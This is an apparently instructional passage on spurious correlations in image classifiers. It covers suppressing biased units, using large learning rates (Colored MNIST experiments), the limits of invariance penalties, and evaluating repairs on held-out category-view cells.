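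Weakening the units instead of silencing them doesn't work. On CelebA, multiplying their activations by 0.2 gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, slightly below the 73.0% without suppression. Refitting can undo the weakening. For example, if the water unit's output shrinks to a fifth, raising its output weight from 3 to 15 restores its full influence.

EVA, another method from 2025, also works on activations. According to Zheng and colleagues, it treats features that produce high confidence as likely to be spurious and erases them.

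### Larger steps during training

A developer who can retrain the network may be able to weaken the cue's influence by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested this on datasets including Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour matches its label in 97.5% of the training images. They measured accuracy on test images in which colour no longer predicts the digit. A ResNet-18 scored between 68.3% and 91.5% depending on the learning rate, and higher rates generally did better. The range was 55.7% to 86.4% for a ResNet-50 but only 72.7% to 76.1% for a network without convolutions.

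Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Networks tend to learn the easy cue first, so early in training they misclassify the images in which cue and label conflict. Large steps make the class scores grow quickly, so these mistakes become more confident. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, and it rises steeply for a confident mistake.

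Suppose a network chooses between two classes by colour alone, and the class that colour favours scores 1 higher than the other. The loss is then 0.31 for an image whose colour matches its class and 1.31 for one whose colour conflicts with it. If 2.5% of images conflict, they contribute about 10% of the total loss. If the scores grow fivefold, the losses become 0.007 and 5.01, and the conflicting images contribute 95%. Training then concentrates on these images, much as if there were more of them. In the experiments, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting images during training.

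The study also followed individual units in two ResNet-18 networks trained on Colored MNIST at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001. The researchers calculated each unit's selectivity for digits and for colours by multiplying Madan and colleagues' selectivity measure by the share of the preferred class that activates the unit. For example, a unit that averages 0.8 for sevens and 0.2 for other digits, and responds to 90% of sevens, has a digit selectivity of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If its colour selectivity is lower, say 0.27, the unit is class-dominant. A unit with higher selectivity for colour than for digits is bias-dominant, which makes it a kind of condition detector.

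At the higher learning rate, nearly all the units that were class-dominant after about ten updates were still class-dominant at the end of training. The same was not true of bias-dominant units. Class-dominant units made up 55.4% of one finished network and 85.9% of the other, though the paper is unclear about which figure belongs to which learning rate. Even 85.9% would be too low to explain why nearly all the early class-dominant units stayed that way. In a network without convolutions, Barsbey and colleagues also saw a large update sharply reduce a neuron's use of the spurious feature, presumably in response to conflicting images.

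This remedy depends on having some training examples in which colour and digit conflict. If every seven were red, a network that followed colour would make no mistakes on sevens, so large steps would have no errors to correct. Learning rates that are too high also make training break down, so the researchers stopped raising them when training diverged or accuracy dropped drastically.

When Barsbey and colleagues kept training past 100% training accuracy, until the loss was below 0.00001, test accuracy hardly changed at either high or low learning rates. Late stopping had helped Sakai and colleagues' networks with missing views and lighting conditions. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but developers can't assume that late stopping will remove a spurious cue.

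### Repairs that raise the score and miss the fault

A network can become invariant to a difference its task depends on. If a digit filter responds identically when a picture is rotated by 180 degrees, it can't separate a 6 from a 9. A left-arrow road sign is the mirror image of a right-arrow one, so training that treats reflections as equivalent would damage a road-sign classifier. The task has to determine which changes the network should ignore, and a penalty on changes in activation can't correct a poor selection.

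Sakai and colleagues' invariance loss is especially broad because it pairs random images of a category and so discourages every difference between them, including view, body colour and car model. This is harmless while the only task is to recognise cars, but it may remove information needed later to tell one car from another.

NeuronTune can also remove useful units. A flower detector may score above zero for "butterfly" but be a core feature for "daisy", and NeuronTune would silence it for both. Zheng and colleagues argue that, in a well-defined task, a unit that is biased for one class can't be a main contributor to another. Their image benchmarks had between two and nine classes, where such conflicts are less likely than among ImageNet's 1,000. Because the threshold is zero, a unit unrelated to the mistakes can also score slightly above it by chance, and this is more likely with more classes.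 In their three-unit demonstration, they suppressed the noise unit along with the spurious one, which did no harm.

Filter scores can rise without any benefit to accuracy. Sakai and colleagues score selectivity as well as invariance to rule out neurons with constant output, but higher selectivity does not guarantee higher accuracy either. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments on Double MNIST, where the cue is a second, brighter digit, networks trained with different batch sizes reached up to 96.6% accuracy with an average selectivity of at most 0.47. Penalising the absolute size of the weights raised selectivity to as much as 0.91, but accuracy with the penalty never exceeded 95.9%.

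### Checking a repair on held-out cells

A developer needs separate cells for choosing the settings and for the final test. In a grid of five categories and five views, the developer can hold out five cells for the test, one from each row and column, and another five, arranged the same way, for choosing λ, the learning rate and when to stop. That leaves 15 for training. Once the developer has used a cell to make any of these choices, a good result on it is no longer evidence that the network can handle new pairings.

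The repaired network should be compared with two normally trained networks. The first is trained on the same 15 cells, with an equally thorough search for settings. The second is trained on 20 cells, including the five used to choose the repair's settings, with the same total number of images. If the second network does better than the repaired one on the test cells, the images from those five cells were more useful as training data than for choosing settings, and the repair wasn't worth doing.

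Detecting a small gain in accuracy takes many images. With 200 images in a cell and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. It is larger if the images all show the same object, because they aren't independent. Training several networks from different starting weights shows how much of the gain remains when the random seed changes. The developer should also check each cell separately, since a large gain in one view can hide a loss in another when the results are averaged.

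A repair can look more successful than it is if it is tested only under easier conditions. In-plane rotations were easier than other rotations for the networks of Cooper and colleagues, so a test on tilted pictures alone would give little evidence about objects turned to show another side. A test for a spurious cue needs images in which the cue and the label conflict.

After a repair, the filters need testing again on the same cells, and the results should include their activations before rescaling and the number of filters that still respond. If accuracy has risen but invariance has not, the repair may still be real, since it could work through the output weights or through combinations of units. If invariance has risen but accuracy has not, ablating the suspected condition detectors will show whether the network still depends on them.

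Finally, the developer has to weigh the gain on new pairings against any loss on familiar ones. A repair that gains 20 points on new pairings and loses 3 on the rest leaves overall accuracy unchanged when new pairings make up about 13% of the images in use. Below that share, the repaired network makes more mistakes overall than the original, but it may still be the better choice if mistakes on unusual images are the dangerous ones.
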